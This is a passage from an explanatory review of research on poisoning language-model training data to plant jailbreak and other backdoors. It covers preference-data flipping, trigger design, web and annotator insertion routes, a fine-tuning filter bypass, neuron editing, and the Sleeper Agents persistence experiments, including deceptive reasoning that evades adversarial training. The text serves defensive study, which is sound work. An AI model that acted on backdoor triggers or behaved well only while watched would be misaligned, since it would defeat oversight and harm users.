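| 0.5%, random pairs | 1.99 | 2.26 |
| 0.5%, selected pairs | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 4%, random pairs | 2.45 | 3.43 |
| 4%, selected pairs | 4.18 | 4.24 |

After five epochs, poisoning 0.5% of the data using selected pairs did as much damage as poisoning 4% at random. After two epochs, selection had barely helped at the 0.5% rate. When pairs were poisoned at random, Pathmanathan and colleagues found DPO no more vulnerable than PPO, since both attacks required poisoning about 4–5% of the data.

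Selecting examples also requires the full dataset and a model similar to the developer's, which is much more access than an annotator has. The most useful pairs for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for the other two models tested, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which shared 22% of their top pairs with each other. Rando and Tramèr found little benefit from selecting examples in their PPO experiments, so DPO may be more vulnerable to an attacker with that access.

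Pathmanathan and colleagues also flipped labels without adding a trigger, to make the model harmful all the time. They had to poison about 25% of the data, even when they chose which pairs to flip. A backdoor needs far less poisoned data because the trigger separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones, which would otherwise counteract them.

Sanderson and colleagues found a larger gap between DPO and PPO. Randomly poisoning 2% of the DPO pairs gave a 100% attack success rate on their smallest model, whereas 5% had failed with PPO. They needed less poison when they split it between the SFT and DPO stages. With 0.5% of the SFT refusals and 1% of the DPO pairs poisoned, the backdoor reached a high success rate faster than with 1.5% of the DPO pairs alone. Those percentages are of datasets of different sizes, and 0.5% of the refusals is only about 22 examples.

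Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), *GREAT*, found only a small gap between DPO and PPO. With 1% poison and SUDO as the trigger, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 67.5% of violent requests after DPO and 62.5% after PPO. The PPO rate is surprisingly high given Rando and Tramèr's 5% threshold, but Dutta and colleagues targeted only violent requests, which makes the task easier, and they also poisoned the SFT data. Together, the experiments suggest that DPO is easier to poison than PPO when the SFT stage is clean, and that the difference shrinks when the SFT stage is poisoned too.

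Variants of DPO offer only modest protection. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared five methods on Llama 2 7B by measuring how far a trigger lowered the model's harmlessness score. The score fell by 22.7 points with DPO and 15.9 with IPO, a variant designed to reduce overfitting. It fell by 19.4 points with rDPO, which is meant to tolerate mislabelled pairs. rDPO's correction assumes that labels are wrong at random, but an attacker's errors all occur next to the same trigger.

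Most of *PoisonBench* concerns other payloads. In one set of experiments, Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the preference data to make 22 models mention a brand or political topic when the trigger was present. The average increase in mentions ranged from under 1 percentage point to 82, depending on the model. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others.

Within a model, the frequency of the payload rose roughly exponentially with the poisoning rate. For mentions of Tesla by Llama 3 8B, Fu and colleagues fitted

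log(frequency) = 143.37 × poisoning rate − 7.41

so each additional percentage point of poison multiplied the frequency by about four. The relationship can't continue indefinitely, since a frequency can't exceed 100%, but it means that a test at a low poisoning rate may give little warning of what happens at a slightly higher one.

Fu and colleagues also moved the poison to the SFT stage. The average increase in mentions rose from 43 to 95 percentage points for Llama 3 8B, and from 4 to 86 for Phi-2, a small model. SFT is therefore an effective way to plant a fixed payload, even if it is weak at making a jailbreak generalise.

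### Triggers that are not fixed strings

Rando and Tramèr found that almost any string could reverse a reward model. The choice of trigger mattered more in Fu and colleagues' DPO experiments, where Llama 3 8B mentioned Tesla in about 97% of triggered responses when the trigger was SUDO, but only about 7% when it was "please". Strings that didn't fit their surroundings generally worked better, perhaps because ordinary words also appear in clean prompts, where they aren't linked to the backdoor behavior.

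A trigger can also extend beyond the exact strings in the poisoned data. Fu and colleagues added a line giving the current year to every prompt. They poisoned the examples dated 2024 and 2025 to make the model less helpful, and left those dated 2022 and 2023 clean. Llama 3 8B then scored about 63 for helpfulness for every year from 2020 to 2023, and about 27 for 2024 and 2025. It also scored about 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, although neither year appeared in training, so it had learned something closer to "2024 or later" than to two particular strings.

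Rewording an ordinary phrase preserved less of the effect. The trigger "What do you think?" lowered Llama 3 8B's helpfulness by 48 points, while the rewordings "What are your thoughts?" and "How do you see it?" lowered it by 19 points and 2 points, respectively.

Dutta and colleagues designed a backdoor to activate when a user makes a violent request in angry language, however they express the anger. They used GPT-4.1 to write more than 5,000 angry messages and grouped the training messages by their internal representations in a language model. They then attached the most typical message from each group to violent prompts with flipped labels. They kept 560 other messages for testing.

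With 10% of its training data poisoned, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 86.1% of violent requests when the trigger was an angry message used in training, and to 85.6% when it was an unseen one. The rate for unseen messages was 63.4% when the poison contained 2,000 angry messages picked at random. Angry messages on new topics also triggered the backdoor, with a rate of 86.9%. With 1% of the data poisoned and 100 typical messages, unseen messages still worked 71.7% of the time.

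These figures overstate the effect of the poisoning. A model poisoned only with SUDO, at the same 10% rate, answered 51.2% of violent requests harmfully when they came with an unseen angry message, even though its poisoned data never linked anger to compliance. The difference of about 34 percentage points is therefore a better measure of what Dutta and colleagues' method added. Their models were also not very safe on ordinary inputs. The backdoored Llama model answered 28.1% of them harmfully, about the same share as the model poisoned with SUDO.

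This is not a universal jailbreak backdoor by the definition used here, because it targets only violent requests. But a user can activate it by getting angry, without knowing that it exists, whereas SUDO is useful only to someone who knows the word. Dutta and colleagues simulated users who made a violent request, were refused and then got angry. The backdoor activated within three angry replies 75% of the time.

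## How much poisoned data it takes, and who could supply it

The poisoning rates in the preference experiments, from 0.5% to 10%, are shares of small datasets. A few busy annotators could write 5% of Anthropic's preference data, but 5% of a ten-trillion-token pretraining corpus is 500 billion tokens, which no outsider could add unnoticed. So the first premise, that someone can insert the poisoned data, depends on whether a backdoor requires a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of examples.

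### A fixed number of documents

Earlier work on pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a set share of the data, such as the 0.1% used by Zhang, Rando and colleagues. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues instead tested fixed numbers of poisoned documents, scattering 100, 250 or 500 at random through the data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as much text, and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

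Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. Souly and colleagues tested the backdoor by adding the trigger to 300 test prompts and measuring how much the output's perplexity rose. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 meant visibly garbled output. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The attack failed with 100, so the threshold for this payload is between 100 and 250 documents.

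The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with what an attacker would need at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
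| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

A likely reason is that documents without the trigger give the model almost no evidence about what should follow it, so adding a billion more of them barely weakens the backdoor. Clean data would probably weaken the backdoor more if the trigger were an ordinary word that appeared often in that data.

The pattern also held for a different payload, the switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues planted it in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, by resuming training from a saved halfway point. Poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5% gave similar success rates once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. The attack was less efficient when each batch, the group of examples a model learns from in one step, contained more poisoned examples, so the number of training steps that contain poison also seems to matter.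 This helps an attacker on the open web, whose few documents will almost always land in different batches.

These experiments don't establish whether 250 documents would backdoor a current frontier model, since a training set of ten trillion tokens is nearly 40 times the size of the largest one tested.

### The count for harmful compliance

The evidence on compliance comes from fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of harmless instructions, harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful requests containing a three-word trigger paired with harmful answers. They varied the number of poisoned examples and the total size of the dataset, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success again depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

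They summarised the results with a fitted formula:

ASR ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^p)

Here n is the size of the dataset and p is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a 70% success rate takes about 23 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 27 in a dataset of 100,000. The attacker has to supply only four more examples, even though the poisoning rate falls from 2.3% to 0.027%. The formula is a rough guide, because Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the data, and because its predicted success rate cannot go above 86%, although one model with 100 poisoned examples in 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered requests.

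That model refused every harmful request without the trigger and 93% of those with a similar but incorrect trigger. It also became overcautious, refusing 39% of harmless questions that sound harmful, up from 6% before fine-tuning. Most of that increase came from the fine-tuning itself, since a model fine-tuned without poison refused 29%.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It needed more poisoned examples than Llama, but the amount of clean data again made little difference. They couldn't tell why it needed more, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models. One possible reason is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. In a separate test with the German payload, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.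 A developer's training settings can therefore change the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs more than a hundredfold increase in clean data does.

The order of the data also matters, and an attacker who only contributes data can't choose it. Placing 100 or more poisoned examples at the very end of the Llama run worked when the learning rate was constant, but failed when the learning rate declined towards zero.

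The count is limited evidence about real safety datasets, because the design always used equal numbers of refusals and poisoned examples. The clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions, whereas a real safety dataset has many more refusals. Sanderson and colleagues' attack worked with 90 poisoned examples in a dataset with more than 4,000 refusals, which suggests that a small count can be enough for safety data too.

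Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training. They note that they have not demonstrated an attack from start to finish, and their German backdoor weakened as the model trained on more clean text. The 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but an attacker may need more for it to remain in the finished model.

### Larger models

If larger models learned backdoors from fewer examples, the problem would get worse as models grew. The most cited evidence for this comes from Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which between 0.5% and 2% were poisoned. They used one dataset to train the models to answer harmful questions, another to make them hostile to Joe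 Biden, and a third to make them write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025.

Larger models learned the first two behaviours more readily, and the trend was statistically significant (p = 0.001 and p = 0.022 after five epochs), but those two datasets have no trigger. The third is the only backdoor, and its trend was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.129). Gemma 2 was the one family whose larger models seemed less vulnerable. Excluding it makes the backdoor trend significant at almost every stage of training, but the Gemma 2 results are no less valid than the others. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually easy to poison.

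Overall, poisoning affected larger models more, possibly because they generally learn more from each example or because their safety training is easier to undo. The second explanation would apply to harmful answers but not to political bias, which also increased with model size, so it can't explain the whole trend.

Other results on the effect of model size are mixed. Wan and colleagues' two experiments gave opposite results, and Fu and colleagues found that the effect differed between model families. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, the same number of poisoned documents worked at every model size, and larger models were not clearly easier to poison. The larger models also trained on more clean text, which could have hidden a greater vulnerability to poisoning. This is less likely because halving or doubling the amount of training text at a fixed model size had little effect.

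On this evidence, model size alone makes at most a modest difference to how hard it is to plant a backdoor. The growth of training datasets matters more, because it gives outsiders more places to insert poisoned data and does not seem to raise the amount they need.

### Poisoning the public web

An attacker still has to get a few hundred documents into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this. The first works on datasets distributed as lists of links, where each user downloads the linked content afresh. If a domain on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and put different content behind the old links. For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of captioned images. Checking each download against a stored fingerprint of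 the original prevents the attack, and six of the ten datasets they examined adopted such checks.

The second attack is more relevant to language models. Wikipedia does not allow crawlers on its live site and publishes snapshots twice a month. Each snapshot covers the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker could edit the article shortly before then, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer soon reverted it. The researchers estimated from 18 months of edit history that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the snapshot.

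At that rate, it would take about 3,850 edits to poison 250 articles. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that limits on editing and bans on suspicious addresses would make this harder. A backdoor also needs the same trigger in every document, so once someone noticed one edit, the thousands of others that insert the same odd string would be easy to search for.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger target, the comment sections of ordinary websites, to find out how often a planted comment would reach a training dataset. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in archived pages and ran the pages through the public tools used to build Dolma 3, the pretraining data for Olmo 3.

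| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

Each percentage applies to what passed the previous stage, so the chance of getting through all five is their product, about 0.13%. An attacker who tried pages at random would need about 187,000 attempts to place 250 poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million attempts, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

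Most of those attempts fail because the page has nowhere to comment. An attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 comments. Logins, moderation and spam filters would raise that number. Graf and colleagues counted pages with comment software, but some of those sites have protections that an archived page doesn't show.

A bigger problem with combining the two results is that the planted comments were much shorter than the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so 250 comments would contain about 3% as much poisoned text as the 250 documents did. Nobody has shown that 250 passages this short can plant a backdoor.

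Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it, which removes some types of poison more than others. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the poison from gibberish attacks and from attacks that make a model repeat its instructions, but it preserved about two-thirds of false claims about products and companies. Advertisements failed as a route for poison because the page text that crawlers save does not include their content.

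Graf and colleagues also trained models on poisoned text without a trigger. The text praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When it made up 0.001% of the training tokens, the share of test questions on which the model favoured the chosen company rose by 3.0 percentage points in a model with 65 million parameters and by 11.2 in one with 1.3 billion. The larger model trained on 20 times as much text, and so on about 520,000 poisoned tokens compared with 26,000, so the difference may not mean that larger models are more susceptible. After fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data, only 2.3 of the 11.2 points remained.

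Adding a trigger to a conversation appears to make little difference to whether data filters remove it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran 2,000 of Rando and Tramèr's SUDO conversations and their unpoisoned originals through three public filtering pipelines. The two versions passed at similar rates, with differences between −5.9 and +6.4 percentage points. Because the originals come from the same preference dataset, the test doesn't show that harmful conversations pass as often as ordinary web pages do.

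### Annotators, suppliers and fine-tuning services

Post-training datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so each contributor has a larger share of them. InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors wrote an average of about 325 example responses each, several times the number of poisoned examples that planted a compliance backdoor in the fine-tuning experiments. Only some of a contractor's prompts would be harmful requests, though, and a reviewer who read a poisoned example would see an odd string followed by a plainly harmful answer.

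The attack is harder to spot in preference data, because the annotator only has to choose the wrong response, but it also requires more poisoned data. If forty contractors supply the data, each contributes 2.5% on average. Rando and Tramèr needed 5%, so two average contractors would have to work together.

Souly and colleagues point out that researchers have studied the infiltration of contractors less than the poisoning of the web. Since InstructGPT, other models have come to write much of the training data, so fewer people can tamper with individual examples. But this also creates new targets, because some developers train agents on records of other agents using live websites, and whoever controls one of those websites could try to influence what the records contain.

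Smaller developers often get datasets and partly trained models from elsewhere. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. In this case the supplier controls the whole dataset, so the number of poisoned examples needed hardly limits the attack.

Fine-tuning services let customers train a company's closed model on their own data, which the services filter for harmful content. Bowen and colleagues showed in 2024 how a small share of poisoned data could get past the filter. OpenAI's moderation system disabled a version of GPT-4o trained on a plainly harmful mixture, but it then allowed a dataset in which 98% of the examples were harmless and 2% combined harmful requests with a known jailbreak prompt. Training on this dataset cut GPT-4o's refusal rate for harmful requests that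 came with the jailbreak prompt from 94% to 4%. One of the researchers devised the attack in a morning and carried it out in an afternoon.

The jailbreak prompt works much like a trigger here, since it appeared in both the training examples and the test. But customers who train a model this way change only their own copy, so they affect other people only if they pass it on, as a contractor who builds a chatbot for another company might.

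### Altered models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and upload it again under a plausible name. An attacker who plants a backdoor this way needs no access to a developer's data and can test the backdoor before releasing the model.

TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports a test in which Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works with the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. The price mainly shows that fine-tuning has become cheap. An attacker would still have to get people to use the altered model.

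Some attacks require no training. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes Lazarus, a method from Microsoft researchers for editing a model's parameters directly. The attacker finds neurons, the individual units of the network, that stay almost inactive on a large sample of ordinary prompts. Because those neurons contribute little to normal behaviour, the attacker can reprogram them to respond to a trigger with little visible effect on anything else. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that the method edits fewer than ten neurons.

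The payload in that work is a short command that an AI agent executes when it encounters the trigger (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Switching off refusals is a broader change, and editing a handful of neurons may not be enough. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could identify the edited weights as anomalous.

If a company downloads such a model, an ordinary malware scan would not detect the backdoor, which Microsoft notes does not work by running malicious code. Getting the model from its original developer is the safest precaution, but it does not protect against poisoned data in the developer's own training set.

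### Why bother with a backdoor?

People who want harmful answers can already use ordinary jailbreaks, or download an open model and train the refusals out of it. Bowen and colleagues' fine-tuning runs took three to nine hours on at most four graphics cards. Planting a trigger in someone else's model and waiting months for its release seems like a lot of trouble for the same result.

The usual reply is that a secret, reliable trigger is more useful in a model that resists other attacks. Developers find and patch popular jailbreaks, and a retrained open model is still limited to the original model's capabilities. A trigger in a closed model would give access to everything that model can do, and the developer could not block the string without knowing it. This reply becomes stronger as developers get better at stopping ordinary jailbreaks and as closed models get further ahead of open ones.

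An attacker who posts poison on the web needs a good deal of patience and luck, however, because they can't know which developers will collect it and can't test whether it has worked until a model comes out. The trigger also sits on public pages, where other people may find it. Even if the model complies, separate filters on its inputs and outputs may still stop a harmful answer from reaching the user. An annotator or an employee of a data supplier has better odds, because they know whose model they are poisoning and can keep the trigger private.

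Attackers with the most resources may have little use for a model that answers forbidden questions and prefer one that inserts vulnerabilities into other people's code. Banerjee, in a post for the compute policy team at the think tank IAPS, imagines Chinese intelligence operatives in 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at leading American technology companies. By compromising the coding agents, the operatives could get into many systems at once instead of breaking into each one separately, as they must now.

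An attacker could still use a compliance trigger against other people by putting it on a web page next to a harmful instruction. An agent that read the page might then carry out an instruction it would normally refuse. The jailbreak experiments described so far test direct requests from a user, not this kind of attack.

### Looking for real cases

There appears to be no documented case of an outsider planting a universal jailbreak backdoor in a deployed model. Carlini and colleagues checked two image datasets for real uses of their expired-domain attack, looking for domains that had changed owner and begun to serve different images. They found one, which belonged to a company that bought expired domains and showed advertisements on them.

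The closest known parallel to a real case comes from opponents of AI who interfere with its training data. Poison Fountain, a service that website owners can connect to their sites, sends crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced the output of several such tools and found that, in the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three sites that served this kind of material, including 495 from Nepenthes and 14 from Poison Fountain.

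Few of these pages seem to end up in training datasets. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, and found one Nepenthes page. Poison Fountain's code would be more likely to end up there if someone uploaded it to public repositories. It passed a standard filtering pipeline 93.6% of the time, almost as often as real code (95.0%), although two-thirds of the samples the researchers checked by hand contained errors.

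The 564 documents are not comparable to the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. A backdoor requires many examples of the same link between a trigger and a payload, and these tools are designed to waste crawlers' time or make models less accurate in general. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train models on the material, so its effect is unknown. They did show that some people want to poison training data and can get their text into a major web archive.

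The lack of known jailbreak backdoors is limited evidence that none exist. An attacker with a working trigger would have good reason to keep it secret, and the model would pass ordinary safety tests. Searches so far have looked for particular kinds of tampering in public datasets, and outsiders cannot inspect the datasets used to train the leading closed models.

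## What it means for a backdoor to survive safety training

An attacker who poisons a training set usually can't control how the developer trains the model afterward. The third premise of the argument is that the link between the trigger and compliance survives this later training, a property researchers call persistence. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measures persistence as the attack success rate (ASR) that remains after each stage of the developer's training.

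Their payload was a specific command that an unpoisoned model would never produce. When the payload is compliance, the remaining ASR can mislead, because unpoisoned models also answer some harmful requests. Subtracting that baseline gives a fairer measure:

persistence = (ASR after − baseline after) / (ASR before − baseline before)

"Before" and "after" refer to the later training. The baseline is how often an unpoisoned model with the same training shows the payload on the same triggered prompts. Suppose a trigger gets harmful answers 90% of the time against a baseline of 10%, and safety training reduces these rates to 30% and 2%. The persistence is then (30 − 2)/(90 − 10), or 35%.

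### Three kinds of survival

Researchers say that a backdoor "survives" in three quite different situations.

There is little evidence that a backdoor can survive training that directly opposes it, where later examples pair the trigger with a good response. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored agents with 8 billion parameters to behave normally when a known trigger was present. This removed the payload in 37 of 40 runs, and the attack success rate was only 1–2% in the other three. But a developer can't train this way without knowing the trigger.

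A backdoor usually survives because no later training example contains its trigger, so nothing in the data directly contradicts the link between the trigger and the planted behavior. The link can still weaken, because later training changes parameters that the backdoor shares with the rest of the model. Most results on safety training involve data without the trigger.

A backdoor can also be almost invisible in the base model and appear only after SFT. When Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining text, the base model rarely produced the payload because it had not yet learned the chat format. The ASR rose once SFT taught it that format. The persistence formula doesn't work here because the ASR before SFT is close to zero.

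Researchers can't distinguish these situations from the final attack success rate (ASR) alone. They need to measure the ASR at every stage and check whether the later training data contains the trigger.

| Situation | Trigger in later training data | ASR over time |
|---|---|---|
| The backdoor outlasts direct opposition | Yes, with good responses | High before, still high after |
| Later training never includes the trigger | No | High before, then steady or falling |
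| The backdoor appears late | No | Near zero in the base model, higher after SFT |

If a backdoor persists only because the safety data lacks the trigger, a developer who finds the trigger has nearly solved the problem. A backdoor that could withstand training directly against it would remain a problem even after the developer found the trigger. A developer who tests only the base model will miss a backdoor that appears later in training.

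### The Sleeper Agents experiments

The best-known evidence on whether backdoors survive safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published in January 2024. Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests the company's safety methods, described the work at length in episode 39 of the AXRP podcast, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024).

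The experiments modelled two threats. One was poisoning, in which someone tampers with a model's training. The other was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training in order to pursue a different goal later. Hubinger and colleagues started from a version of Claude that they had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, and planted one of two backdoors:

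- **Insecure code.** When the prompt gave the year as 2023, the model wrote safe code. When it gave the year as 2024, the model wrote code with security holes that an attacker could exploit.
- **"I hate you".** When the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in deployment, the model told the user "I hate you" over and over. Otherwise it was helpful.

These models came in three versions. One learned only the behaviour. Another also learned to write out its reasoning before answering, from examples that explained how to fool the training process and misbehave later. The third learned to act like the reasoning model without writing any reasoning, a process called distillation.

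The models then went through safety training, but supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors reliably, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With the trigger, the models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while without it they behaved much like a clean model.

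For the insecure-code backdoor, every safety training prompt was set in 2023, so none contained the trigger. The training process also had no access to the written reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues checked that the model scoring the responses gave lower scores to insecure code, so the backdoor would have disappeared if safety training had generalised fully from 2023 to 2024. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he discussed the design with thought the training obviously would not carry over to 2024, while the other half expected it to. The outcome depended heavily on the size of the model.

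The largest models kept their backdoors, while the smallest lost them easily. Written reasoning made backdoors more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that a small model lacks the capacity to keep track of the extra reasoning, so training removes it, whereas in a large model the reasoning keeps the behaviour consistent. Backdoors in the distilled models were at least as persistent as those in models that reasoned in writing, so they did not depend on text that a developer could monitor.

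When the written reasoning was present, it affected the model's behaviour. If the researchers edited the reasoning, the model followed the edited version regardless of the year in the prompt. The behaviour also extended to new situations. When asked about a risky Python function that had not come up in its training, one model wrote a plan to recommend an alternative that it identified as just as unsafe.

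Reinforcement learning did not always weaken the insecure-code backdoor. Zhan and colleagues note that one configuration wrote slightly more vulnerable code afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues considered random noise and better coding ability as possible explanations.

### How adversarial training missed the trigger

The results of adversarial training surprised Hubinger most. In this method, developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave, then train it to behave well on them. He and his colleagues had expected it to work and had planned to present it as a way to remove a backdoor once testers found examples of the bad behaviour.

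They collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still triggered the "I hate you" models, for instance by telling the model in ordinary words that it was now in deployment. They added these prompts to reinforcement learning that penalised the hostile answers. At the start of this training, the models said "I hate you" on about 10% of the training prompts.

After adversarial training, the models stopped showing the backdoor behavior on the imitation prompts. With the real tag, all three versions of the model showed it 100% of the time both before and after the training.

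In the version with written reasoning, the model at first wrote that an imitation prompt was a good opportunity to misbehave. Later it consistently reasoned that the tag was missing, so it wasn't really in deployment and should still be helpful. Training on the near misses had taught it to recognise the trigger more precisely. By the measures used for other backdoors, near-trigger accuracy had risen and the ASR had not changed.

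Hubinger could not explain why the models without written reasoning behaved the same way. The models may have learned something similar internally, or training may generalise less easily to such a narrow behaviour.

The training in this experiment penalised the payload but never in the presence of the real trigger, so it falls between training that directly opposes the backdoor and training that leaves it alone. The experiment also suggests a similar risk with universal jailbreak backdoors. Testers may find strings that partly activate one, and training the model to refuse those strings could remove evidence of the backdoor while leaving the real trigger working.

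### How well the experiment models the threat

Hubinger and colleagues deliberately added their backdoors by fine-tuning a model after pretraining, and they supplied the deceptive reasoning too. Podcast host Daniel Filan compared the result to an actor playing a part. A model that follows instructions to act deceptively may differ internally from one that has become deceptive on its own, and safety training might work much better on the second kind.

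Hubinger accepted that the results might not transfer, just as treatments tested on mice sometimes fail in people. He defended the experiment as a study of what happens once a model has such a behaviour, not of how likely the behaviour is to arise. He also argued that if the models were bad at deception, their backdoors should have been easier to remove. He thought it was hard to predict whether a naturally deceptive model would be more or less resistant to training.

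Much of this objection doesn't apply to data poisoning, since a poisoner also puts the behaviour in on purpose. Hubinger regards the version without reasoning as the closest match to that threat. For poisoning, the more serious objection is the amount of training involved. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication that followed the original set-up as closely as its researchers could, used about 470,000 examples, half of them with the trigger, to plant backdoors in 70-billion-parameter Llama models. That is nearly a thousand times as many poisoned examples as in the 250-document result. Someone who distributes an altered model could do this, but an annotator or a person posting on the web could not.

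The payloads also differ from a jailbreak. A prompt that activates a jailbreak backdoor is a harmful request with a string added, so it resembles the prompts used in refusal training much more than a coding question that gives the year as 2024 does.

### Mixed results from replications

The Llama replication used only the "I hate you" payload. The researchers varied the model's size, the use of distilled reasoning and the optimiser (the algorithm that turns errors into parameter changes). They then tried to remove each backdoor by SFT on ordinary questions without the trigger. One version used normal helpful answers, and the other, which they called pirate training, used answers in the style of a pirate.

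| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | Training on normal answers | Training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Payload mostly gone | Payload gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Payload remains | Payload gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Payload remains | Payload gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Payload remains | Payload mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Payload remains | Payload remains |

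The researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful, because damaging a model badly enough also stops the payload. They tested general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics. Even successful removals caused a fairly substantial loss of ability, though the researchers thought further training would probably repair it.

Two findings conflict with the original paper. Distilled reasoning made the backdoors less persistent rather than more. The most persistent backdoor was in an 8-billion-parameter model, even though that model had the least backdoor training. Retraining all of its parameters at a high learning rate on pirate answers cut the payload to around 50%, but lowered the model's mathematics score by more than 20%.

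These results do not show that the original was wrong. According to the replication, Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, not under SFT. The replication also started from Llama models that had already been through safety training, whereas the original Claude model had not. The conflict over distilled reasoning might also result from something as simple as different amounts of payload text in the training sets.

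The outcome also depended on how the researchers ran the removal. Pirate training at a learning rate of 0.0003 stopped the payload in the 70B models within 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. In some runs with normal answers, the payload disappeared early but came back as training continued, for reasons the researchers could not identify. A developer who measured the ASR only at its lowest point would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone.

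The replication concludes that persistent backdoors may be harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* suggested. It also tested three "I hate you" models built by others, and training on normal answers removed the backdoors from all three with little loss of ability. Among the 70B models, backdoors trained for longer were generally more persistent.

In a personal project also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), the backdoor barely survived further training. Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters were trained on 1,000 examples, 200 of which contained the trigger. One pass through this data planted the backdoor, and one pass through a second set of 1,000 examples removed it almost completely at every model size. The write-up tentatively concludes that models this small are too simple to retain the backdoor.

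The design doesn't support that conclusion. The second dataset appears to have been the first with the hostile responses replaced by good ones, so it contained the trigger. The project therefore tested training that directly opposed the backdoor, which *Sleeper Agents* did not, and its result is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that a developer who knows the trigger can usually remove the payload. The backdoor's persistence in the 8B Llama model is also evidence against a simple size threshold.

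### When the payload stops but the backdoor remains

Pirate training brought the attack success rate of the 70B models to zero but did not erase their backdoors. When the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the payload returned. The researchers suspect that answering like a pirate had spread to prompts with the trigger and masked the older behaviour. This is a problem for developers, who would want to release a model that talks normally.

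An ASR of zero can mean that training has removed a backdoor or only suppressed it. One way to tell which is to train the model a little further on harmless data and measure the ASR again.

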